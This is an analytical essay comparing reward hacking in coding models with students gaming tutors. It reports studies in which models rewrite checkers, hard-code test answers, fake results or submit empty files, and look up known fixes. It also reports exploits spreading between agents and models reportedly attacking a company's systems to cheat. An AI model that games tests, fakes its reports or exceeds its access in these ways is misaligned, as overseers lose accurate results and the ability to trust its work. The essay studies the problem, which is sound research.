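Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples written by a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of those examples contain cheating.

Their task comes from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for its answer, and the other contains the code that checks the answer. The researchers can verify exactly whether an answer is right, so they can count every case in which the check passes but the original problem is unsolved.

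The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as developers commonly do. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the check to accept anything. The filter kept these solutions because they passed. They made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without these examples. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated on the game after fine-tuning alone, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rate peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The rate stayed below 20% for two smaller models and near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

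When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated under the same reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that those few examples caused the change in that model. They had made cheating just likely enough to appear among the eight attempts at each problem, and rewarding it then made it more common.

The examples also influenced how a model cheated. One problem gave the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the check to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat on its own, calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Each model used its own method nearly every time it cheated.

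To test whether the share of cheating examples mattered, the researchers prepared sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. In all three small models, cheating rose most slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B had cheated on fewer than 20% of problems after the original fine-tuning, but it reached about 80% with all three sets.

### From changing the check to hard-coding

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, with the rest hidden. A language model read every program that passed the visible tests and judged whether the program had copied the tests' answers or returned a fixed value to pass them. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers' judgements.

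Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited them rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final shares were between 10% and 14%. In one exercise, the tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for the list [1, 4, 9]. Qwen3-8B wrote a program that returned those two answers for those two lists and 0 for everything else.

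The primed models had learned to rewrite the check on Countdown, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit rewards, not a single technique. However, the HumanEval prompt used the same two-file layout as the Countdown prompt and also told the model it would be rewarded only if the test passed. The models may instead have learned to cheat on that kind of prompt.

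The researchers counted only programs that passed the visible tests, so the shares could have risen because exploits became more common or because honest solutions became rarer. The second explanation is plausible because, on Countdown, some models stopped using correct methods they had used earlier in training.

### Models that hardly learned to exploit

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a much less successful attempt to produce the behaviour. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were as simple as adding a particular comment to the program. The prompts contained hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, that a model could in principle use to work out the exploit.

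The researchers tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models learned exploits very slowly or not at all unless they were told to look for them. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

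EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but Qwen3-32B was more reluctant to use them. EleutherAI suspects that such reluctance also explains the slow learning in its earlier experiments.

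Other experiments suggest that the model family is only part of the explanation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained GPT-OSS and the fully open Olmo family on contest problems. When the researchers described three exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all the models learned to use them under most settings. In another version, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt but first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The Olmo models then learned to exploit the tests, but the GPT-OSS models did not. To get this result, the researchers had to use larger groups of attempts, settings that encouraged exploration, and harder problems.

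Yet GPT-OSS-120B found exploits without any such preparation in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, although the researchers had arranged the problems to encourage exploration. Kimi's most common exploit was hard-coding the expected outputs. GPT-OSS sometimes replaced the program that ran the test commands with one that always reported success.

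| Study | Model | Help in finding exploits | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | None, but one exploit worked on every problem | Learned to exploit |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | None | Did not learn |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Examples, 1.2% of which cheated | Learned to exploit |
| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Disguised hints | Learned very slowly, if at all |
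| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | Documents describing exploits | Did not learn |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | Exploits described in the prompt | Learned under most settings |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B | Problems arranged to encourage exploration | Learned to exploit |

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS each appear on both sides, so neither family is simply immune to exploitation or prone to it. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but their results fit the account of exploration above. A model has to find an exploit often enough for training to reward it, and the same exploit has to work again on later problems. The same trick kept working in Deng's experiments, but EleutherAI's training had 26 kinds of exploit, so a trick rewarded on one problem would usually have been useless on the next.

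Yudelson and Ivanov did use varied exploits, and their models still learned, but within limits. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped if it failed. The researchers think training gave the models a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to obtain reward. They also found almost no other misconduct by the models.

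### Comparing released models

The experiments so far used training deliberately designed to be exploitable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 13 models that companies had released. Each task had several steps, such as preparing data, training a small model on it and reporting how well that model worked. The tasks could be done honestly, but they also offered shortcuts.

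The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek then developed V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. It does not seem to reflect a large difference in ability, since V3 succeeded on 78% of tasks and R1-Zero on 81%.

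In one case, R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that the script checked only for a report containing three numbers and a file containing the trained model. R1-Zero made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

These figures compare two models that were trained differently after a common starting point, not one model before and after reinforcement learning, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Many of the exploits also did not involve hard-coding answers to visible tests. Across all 13 models, the most common kind was skipping required steps or faking their results.

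OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with an exploitation rate of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, which relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because Thaman could check how the developer had trained the models only for the DeepSeek pair. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks, although Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead to a high rate of exploitation.

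### Exploits that spread between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's programs, so an exploit one model learned in training can reach models without that training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens.

The researchers first taught two small models to exploit tests, using documents about the testing software followed by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test run early with a signal that meant success. They then gave other models up to ten passing programs that one of these two models had written for different problems, and asked them to solve a new problem. They counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the normal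 tests and failed a stricter check that the trick could not affect.

| Model that saw ten programs | Exploit rate, programs by Qwen | Exploit rate, programs by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Qwen's trick probably spread more easily because a configuration file looks normal in a project and a command to quit early does not. Agents that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing.

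A model with a low rate in the table can still be susceptible to this influence. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its program after seeing the errors, it adopted an exploit in 14.5% of cases if it had seen three of Qwen's programs, and in 24.9% if it had seen ten. Llama-3.3-70B rarely copied exploits from the Qwen and Gemma agents' code, even after a failed attempt, but it often followed exploits in the Qwen agent's written plans. Llama used an exploit on 40.9% of problems when the Qwen agent planned the work and revised its plans after each failure, and on none when the planner had not learned to exploit tests.

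The researchers also worked out when an exploit should spread through a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing programs by the agent before it. Suppose a small fraction x of those programs contain an exploit. The chance that an agent sees one is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that it copies an exploit after seeing one, so that about kθx of its attempts are exploits. If it solves a fraction u of problems honestly, the share of exploits among its passing programs is about kθx/u. Each agent therefore multiplies the share by

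R = kθ / u

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five programs to look at and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 for an agent that solves 80% of problems honestly and about 1.7 for one that solves 30%. Harder work leaves fewer honest solutions to dilute the exploits.

In the experiments, exploits became more common along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on problems that the model solved at most half the time. The agents also added code comments justifying the exploit, and these became more persuasive from one agent to the next. After a failed first attempt, Llama-3.3-70B adopted an exploit in 38.1% of cases when it had seen ten programs written by the sixth agent after Gemma in one such chain. It never did so when the ten programs were by Gemma itself. The formula assumes that the chance of copying stays the same, so it leaves out this growing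 persuasiveness.

This copying doesn't change the receiving models' weights, so an agent that starts without the shared programs doesn't have the habit. A model could acquire it if a developer later trained the model on the team's work. A filter that kept every program that passed its tests would also keep the exploits, as the filter in the Countdown experiment kept o4-mini's exploits.

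## When exploitation happens: difficulty, ability and task design

Research on students who game tutoring systems predicts that exploitation will be most common where ability is lowest, and that task design will explain more of it than individual differences do. Education researchers disagree about the second prediction. Among coding models, weaker ones exploit tests more by some measures and stronger ones by others.

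### Gaming on known and unknown steps

In the 2004 classrooms, the students who gamed most had low pre-test scores. But the harm from gaming also depends on which steps a student games. Researchers call gaming harmful when it goes with poor learning, and non-harmful when the student learns normally anyway. The usual explanation is that students whose gaming is harmful game the steps they know least, while the others game steps they already know and want to get past.

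To see why this would matter, suppose that working through a step honestly gives a student who lacks the skill a 20% chance of acquiring it. Gaming the step then lowers the expected chance of learning the skill there by 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points, if there is a 20% chance that the student already knows it, but by only one point if that chance is 95%.

Gaming an unfamiliar step is not always harmful, however. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites earlier research which found that, on steps where students had little prior knowledge, those who avoided help and failed repeatedly learned more than those who asked for hints. A detector might well flag those repeated failures as guessing. The same behaviour can also be associated with different results in different tasks. In one version of the algebra tutor, the detector's most common pattern was associated with slightly more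 learning when students filled in tables and slightly less when they chose from menus, though neither association was statistically significant.

### Lesson or student

In 2007 Ryan Baker tested whether gaming depends more on the lesson or on the student by comparing how much of the variation in gaming (r²) each explained in two tutors. *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, a project summary by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, gives the results.

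| Tutor | Predictor | Number of parameters | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-school mathematics | Lesson | 35 | 0.55 |
| | Student | 240 | 0.16 |
| Algebra | Lesson | 21 | 0.18 |
| | Student | 58 | 0.18 |

The tie in algebra favours the lesson because there were more students than lessons, and sorting data into more groups accounts for more variation even if the groups are meaningless. If all 58 students had done all 21 lessons, meaningless student labels would account for about 5% of the variation and meaningless lesson labels for under 2%. The lesson's real advantage would then be only about three percentage points, far less than in the middle-school tutor.

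Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011) came to the opposite conclusion in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*. They studied six college physics classes that used Andes for homework and test preparation, and built their own detector to label gaming in the logs. The student's identity predicted gaming better than the problem the student was working on. This surprised the researchers, so they repeated the analysis on high-school students using an algebra tutor from the same family as Baker's, and got the same result. An earlier conference paper from the project, *An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), reports that individual differences affected where and how students gamed.

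Both results could be right, because the studies compared different things. Baker compared lessons, which can differ in their layout, hints and kinds of question. Muldner and colleagues compared problems, and problems within one tutor tend to share most of those features, so the situation would explain less of the variation. College students doing homework also choose when and where to work, whereas a school class shares a room and a teacher, so individual differences probably show more among the college students. An r² depends on the mix of students and tasks, so a different mix can change whether the student or the situation explains more.

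*Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports that a later comparison, by Paquette and Ryan Baker in 2017, found that gaming varied more between learning environments than between student populations. This is further evidence for the importance of the situation. It does not contradict Muldner and colleagues, because two populations can have similar average levels of gaming even if the individuals within each differ a great deal.

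### What heavily gamed lessons had in common

If the lesson affects how much students game, something about its design should explain why. In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues described 21 algebra lessons using their catalogue of 79 features, and used a detector to label gaming in about 1.2 million student actions. They statistically combined the features into six factors, one of which accounted for 29% of the variation in gaming between lessons.

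Students gamed more in lessons with abstract hints, hints that did not help them on later steps, unclear toolbar icons, or one number standing for two quantities. Text beyond the mathematics, such as a story meant to add interest, went with less gaming. The researchers then added two features to the model, whether it was unclear where to begin the first problem and whether the lesson taught equation solving. Teaching equation solving was associated with less gaming. Together with the original factor, these two features accounted for 56% of the variation in gaming.

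Most of these features make a lesson confusing rather than easy to exploit. Lessons had somewhat more gaming when more of their final hints contained the answer, but the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A student may game a confusing lesson because guessing is the quickest way to find out which answer the software will accept.

The 56% figure is probably too high. With only 21 lessons, three random predictors would account for about 15% of the variation on average, and choosing the best predictors from a long list raises that further. Three of the 79 features individually had a statistically significant link with gaming. If none of them mattered and the researchers tested them all, about four would appear significant by chance.

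Baker later defended open-ended studies of this kind as a way to find hypotheses for experiments. He considered the strictest corrections for multiple tests so conservative that studies using them usually find nothing. At the time, his group was testing a tutor that it had redesigned to remove the features associated with gaming. Such an experiment is needed because lessons differ in many ways at once, including difficulty. In *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors* (2013), Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues still wrote that the influence of design on gaming was not understood.

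The published paper wrongly reported that students gamed significantly more in lessons without any story problems. The *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"* reports that students gamed those lessons less than the lack of text would predict. Adding text may therefore reduce gaming only in lessons that already have some text, or something else about equation-solving lessons may have discouraged gaming.

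### Menus and tables

The algebra-tutor experiments better separate the effects of task and student because each student worked in several formats. The coefficients in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* imply the following rates for a typical student in the first experiment.

| Format | Actions flagged as gaming |
|---|---|
| Choosing an explanation from a menu | 27% |
| Finding expressions in an equation to match descriptions | 12% |
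| Writing an expression in a text box | 11% |
| Filling in a table | 3% |

Prior knowledge was clearly related to gaming only when students chose from a menu or matched expressions to descriptions. On menus, a student one standard deviation below average on the pre-test would have about 31% of actions flagged as gaming, and one equally far above average about 24%. On tables, both would have about 3%. Low prior knowledge therefore predicted gaming mainly where another try took little effort.

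The researchers suggest that some of these students were learning by trial and error rather than avoiding the work. The formats also came with different hints and tested different skills, so the menus may not have caused all the extra gaming. On tables, students gamed mostly in their first few attempts. The researchers think the table instructions were unclear, which fits the 2009 findings.

### Coding agents on hard repairs

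Gui published the most direct evidence on difficulty for coding agents in November 2026. The study used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models tried each task three times with the same tools and instructions. They could read the code and propose a fix but could not change anything. They also could not access the finished fix, and Gui counted how often they looked for it.

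More models tended to look for the answer when the task was harder. No model looked for it when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or to add a missing file-type label for an image format. Seven of the eight did when the task was to stop LLVM from writing debugging sections for modules that had no debugging information.

Models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching for the answer when that stalled. In one run on a video decoder, however, the model started searching before it had run out of honest approaches. It remembered that the project had since fixed the bug, tried to download the newer code, and then searched the local copy for it. When all of this failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

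Gui's measure of difficulty has a weakness. It is the standard deviation of the reward over repeated attempts at a task, which is highest when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For a simple pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p))

The measure is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.3 when it succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time. It identifies tasks at the edge of a model's ability but cannot distinguish very easy tasks from nearly impossible ones. Gui's results therefore show that attempts rise as tasks approach that edge, but not whether they keep rising beyond it.

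### Fetching answers and help abuse

A coding agent that looks for a published fix to copy is doing something closer to help abuse than to systematic guessing. Guessing works only if the software marks each attempt right or wrong, while a student who abuses help and an agent that copies a fix can both get a complete answer without that feedback. Limiting how often the agent can run the tests, or how much detail they report, would therefore not stop it from copying.

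The comparison is imperfect because a tutor's designers include the last hint on purpose, for students who are stuck, whereas a leaked fix is usually an oversight by whoever set up the evaluation. Outside an evaluation, checking whether someone has already fixed a bug is often good engineering, so Gui did not count a routine look through the project's history, even if it happened to reveal later work.

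### Answers that the model did not need

Jain's June 2026 article, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes tests by Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer. Cursor had an auditing model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved a known fix instead of working it out, mostly by finding it on the public web. When Cursor removed the project history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

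Together, these figures suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. If 63% of an 87.1% score came from retrieval, then retrieval accounted for about 55 percentage points, but blocking it lowered the score by only 14. The model apparently still solved about three-quarters of those tasks when it could not look up the answer. This is only an estimate, since it combines an audit with a separate set of runs and the auditor may have misjudged some attempts.

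This looks more like gaming a known step than an unknown one, which counts against the prediction that exploitation is most common where ability is lowest. A benchmark score does not distinguish the two cases, though it is inflated only when the model copies a fix it could not have written. Only the 14 points that disappeared clearly came from such fixes.

How easily a model can reach the answer may matter. Models had web access in Cursor's original runs, so looking up a fix could be less work than deriving one, even for an easy bug. In Gui's experiment there was nothing to find, and models generally turned to searching after legitimate attempts had stalled. None of the studies described here tested this explanation by varying both difficulty and ease of access in the same experiment.

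### Task or model

Gui's published results allow a rough version of Baker's 2007 calculation, with models in place of students. This version covers nine of the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks and excludes a tenth task, on which Gui considers much of the searching to have been ordinary engineering. It records only whether each model ever searched for the answer on each task. On this measure, the task accounts for about 31% of the variation and the model for about 32%.

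This tie depends on which models are in the sample. Gui also ran Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and it made no attempts on any of the nine tasks. Including it changes the figures to 25% for the task and 39% for the model. The models ranged from MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which went looking for the answer on eight of the nine tasks, to Kimi K2.7, which did so on none, although both had the same tools and instructions.

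These nine tasks also share one environment, just as the physics problems in Andes share one interface. The calculation therefore leaves out differences between environments, which can be larger. Opus 4.8 made no attempts on these tasks but retrieved most of its successful fixes in Cursor's tests, where it had web access. The prompts and tools also differed, and Jain notes that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to work without stopping. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less under the strictest prompt than under the loosest.

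This supports the prediction that changing the environment can matter more than changing the model, but it doesn't show that it usually does. Researchers chose the loosest and strictest prompts to be far apart, and comparing extremes makes the effect of design look large. A fair test would run many models in many realistic environments and compare how much of the variation in exploitation each explains, adjusting for the number of models and environments.

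### Whether stronger models exploit more

The evidence on capability is just as divided. Rogero (2026) reviewed it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published in September by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from advanced AI. He concluded that more capable models exploit their tests in more sophisticated ways, but called the results "mixed" on whether they exploit them more often.

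| Source | What it measures | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate | Smaller gaps in stronger models |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passes on tasks that no correct program can pass | More cheating in stronger models, except among Claude models |
| Jain | Points lost when the answers are out of reach | Larger losses in newer Claude models, but not in GPT models |
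| METR | Cheating on its software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up |

The claim about sophistication is easier to support. Early examples in Rogero's review include a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. By 2026, METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had to complete. Weaker models could not have carried out such attacks, so this trend does not show that stronger models have a greater tendency to cheat.

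Cursor's figures for successive Claude models are the clearest evidence of a rising trend. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs in several programming languages, blocking access to the answers had these effects at the highest effort setting:

| Model | Answers within reach | Answers blocked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
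| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by about 15 points and the restricted score by 6, so more than half of the improvement depended on access to known fixes. The gap between the two scores also depends on how long the model works, since it was only 5.2 points for Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting. At their highest tested settings, GPT-5.4 had a gap of 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 had a gap of 3.4, so the gap did not grow in the newer model.

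Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its customers compare its Composer model with other companies' models, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But when Cursor blocked the answers on SWE-bench Pro, Composer lost 20.7 points, the most of any model in the study, and went from 12 points behind Opus 4.8 to 19.

A simple model shows how these measures can disagree. Let q be the chance that a model solves a task honestly, a the chance that it tries to exploit the tests if it cannot, and s the chance that the exploit works. It then tries an exploit on a share (1 − q)a of tasks and succeeds with one on a share (1 − q)as. Suppose two models are equally willing to exploit tests and differ only in ability:

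| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly (q) | 30% | 70% |
| Tries an exploit if it cannot (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Exploit works (s) | 10% | 80% |
| Tasks with an attempted exploit | 35% | 15% |
| Tasks with a successful exploit | 3.5% | 12% |

The stronger model attempts fewer than half as many exploits as the weaker one, but succeeds with more than three times as many. Exploitation therefore appears to fall with capability if researchers count attempts, but to rise if they count successes.

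On impossible tasks, q is zero by design. Both models would then attempt exploits half the time, but the weaker one would pass 5% of the tasks and the stronger one 40%. *ImpossibleBench* counts passes, so its measured cheating rate could rise with capability even if willingness to cheat stayed the same. SpecBench's gap also includes honest but unfinished programs that pass the visible tests, and stronger models produce fewer of those.

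The example assumes that models exploit tests only when they cannot solve the task. Cursor's results suggest that models also look up answers they could have worked out, and a model that does this will have a higher rate than these formulas give. Models can also differ in how willing they are to exploit tests, since developers train against cheating with varying success. That may be why the GPT and Claude families show different trends.

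Even a single model can look honest or dishonest depending on the measure. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor blocked access to the answers, but its gaps on SpecBench were over 40 points. Rogero reports that METR found the model trying to exploit the grading in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks.

Evaluators also tend to replace tasks once models can solve them, so models are always tested near the limit of their ability. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that models which never exploited a benchmark's standard tasks sometimes exploited harder versions. A developer could therefore see little cheating on this year's tasks and more on next year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

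In contrast to the rise that Cursor found, the review by Luo and colleagues found far fewer violations in the newest models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, than in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in access to the version history may explain some of the fall.

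## Why students do it and why a trained policy does it

When two students with equally low pre-test scores face the same confusing menu, one may guess while the other reads the hint. Ability and task design don't explain that difference, so education researchers have asked students about their goals and feelings. A coding model can answer a questionnaire too, but training shaped its answers along with the rest of its behaviour, so researchers have to infer what drives the model from what it does.

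### Performance goals and learned helplessness

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) suggested two motives for the gaming they saw in classrooms. One was a performance orientation, or caring more about doing well than about learning. The other was learned helplessness, in which repeated failure convinces people that effort makes no difference.

Performance goals seemed the more likely explanation, because students who had them were already known to ask teachers for help before trying a problem themselves, which looks a lot like help abuse. In 2005, Baker, Roll and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* with 102 students who were using the scatterplot lesson. One question asked whether students would rather the tutor set problems they would get right or problems that would teach them a lot, even if they looked less smart.

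The correlation between performance goals and harmful gaming was 0.00. Unlike students who game, students with performance goals took about half a second longer than their classmates over a typical action and made slightly fewer errors. They finished about as many steps (159 against 155) and learned about as much. They may have wanted to do well on every step, and guessing 1, 2, 3 produces a string of errors.

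A larger study confirmed the result. *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) combined the 2005 data with questionnaires from 108 more Cognitive Tutor students and 323 ASSISTments users, and tested 13 possible motives in all. Only one of the five ASSISTments questions about performance goals had even a marginally significant link with gaming, although 9 of the 18 teachers surveyed had put performance goals among their top three explanations.

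Learned helplessness is harder to judge because none of the questionnaires measured it directly, and the nearest questions were about effort and talent. ASSISTments students who believed that hard work would help them in mathematics gamed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). Believing that some people are just good at mathematics made no significant difference. One teacher described students who were behind their grade, assumed they could not learn the material and began to guess. This closely fits learned helplessness, but it is one teacher's impression. Anxiety, which one might expect in such students, was not linked to gaming in the 2005 data.

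### Dislike, frustration and boredom

Dislike of the subject and frustration did better. The table gives some of the correlations from the three questionnaire studies.

| What the student reported | Students in the study | Correlation with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Being good at mathematics | 323 | −0.26 |
| Trying to finish whatever they begin | 108 | −0.26 |
| Finding many problems frustratingly hard | 323 | 0.23 |
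| Liking mathematics class | 323 | −0.21 |
| Finding mathematics boring | 108 | 0.19 (marginal) |
| Wanting to get through as many problems as possible | 323 | 0.10 (marginal) |
| Fearing they would do poorly on a new problem | 102 | −0.04 (not significant) |

These relationships are weak, and even a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in gaming. The studies also tested more than 40 questions, so about two would look significant by chance. The results for being good at mathematics, liking the class and finding the problems too hard remain significant after a strict correction for this, and all three come from ASSISTments.

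Those three probably do not measure separate motives. Baker and colleagues counted "I am good at math" as evidence about liking the subject, but it is at least as much a report of ability. A student who is bad at mathematics will probably find the problems too hard, dislike the class and game the tutor, and a questionnaire cannot show which of these came first. The students also filled in the ASSISTments survey at the end of the year, when some may have found the problems hard because they had gamed their way past the earlier ones.

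The researchers did rule out some explanations. The 2005 study had found that students who gamed harmfully tended to dislike computers and the tutor (correlations of about −0.2). Baker and colleagues suggested that these students might think a computer could not give useful help or did not care whether they learned, or that they might be quietly refusing to work. The follow-up with 108 students found no significant link between gaming and either thinking the tutor uncaring or passively resisting unwelcome tasks. Doubts about the tutor's help had a marginal link. Among the ASSISTments students, disliking the software did not predict gaming.

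Frustration was the teachers' favourite explanation, and 12 of the 18 put it in their top three. But a questionnaire about a whole year cannot show whether a student was frustrated just before gaming. Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, used repeated observations instead. Observers noted each student's apparent emotion and what the student did the next time they looked. The researchers then calculated

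L = [P(gaming next | bored now) − P(gaming)] / [1 − P(gaming)]

and did the same for the other emotions. L is 0 if boredom makes gaming no more likely than usual, and 1 if gaming always follows it.

In Aplusix, an algebra tutor, L for gaming after boredom was 0.129. A student who normally games in 2% of observations would therefore game in about 15% of those that follow boredom. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, L was 0.037 and not significant. Three students there were bored more than a third of the time, and they gamed in 26% of the observations that followed boredom. The five who were bored less often never gamed after boredom. Frustration was never followed by gaming in the 39 Aplusix students who showed it, and it made no difference to how often students gamed in The Incredible Machine.

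This counts against the teachers' view, though the method favours detecting boredom over brief frustration. Observers returned to each Aplusix student only every three minutes. Boredom was the most persistent emotion in the study, so a bored student was often still bored at the next visit. Observers would have missed a student who got frustrated, guessed through one step and cheered up between visits. The two kinds of study may also be measuring different things, since a student can find the problems too hard all year without looking frustrated on a given afternoon. Boredom also doesn't always lead to gaming. According to Baker, students in later studies in American classrooms often relieved it by going off task.

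Other people in the room also affect gaming. Baker observed students who resumed gaming as soon as the teacher walked away, so the teacher's presence had changed their behavior without removing their reason for gaming. Baker and colleagues saw students teach each other new ways to game. Students who gamed more in one lesson also tended to game more in another, but the correlation was only 0.22, so a lasting personal tendency explains at most a small part of the behavior.

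### What students think about while gaming

Most of these motives suggest that a student who games has stopped thinking. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, checked this by having ten university students talk while they solved chemistry problems in a tutor. A researcher prompted anyone who fell silent for more than five seconds. The team divided the logs into 117 excerpts of eight actions each, judged that 39 contained gaming, and compared what the students said in those 39 with what they said in the rest.

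| | Without gaming | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 74 | 105 |
| Processed information, such as a question, hint or feedback | 24% | 46% |
| Noticed an error | 19% | 26% |
| Stated a goal or plan | 27% | 21% |

The students talked about 18% more while gaming, after the researchers adjusted for how talkative each student was. They also moved more often from reading a hint straight to entering an answer, and less often from a plan to an answer. One student read out a hint about where a number should go, said "Let's see what that means" and typed the number in. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for an earlier description of gaming as "self-regulated non-learning", in which the student manages the task but with some aim other than learning from it.

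The result on hints partly follows from how the researchers identified gaming. They treated asking for hints in quick succession as one sign of it, and students who have just opened a hint are likely to read it aloud. The result on planning is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to about 8 of 39 excerpts against 21 of 78, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The paper's confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.54 to 0.55, is implausibly narrow for so few excerpts. The participants were also adults paid to take part, who may game for different reasons than bored 13-year-olds.

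Still, the transcripts suggest that gaming involves some thought. The same goes for coding agents, whose exploits can be laborious. Codex, for example, wrote a 2,900-line lookup table in place of a C compiler.

### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

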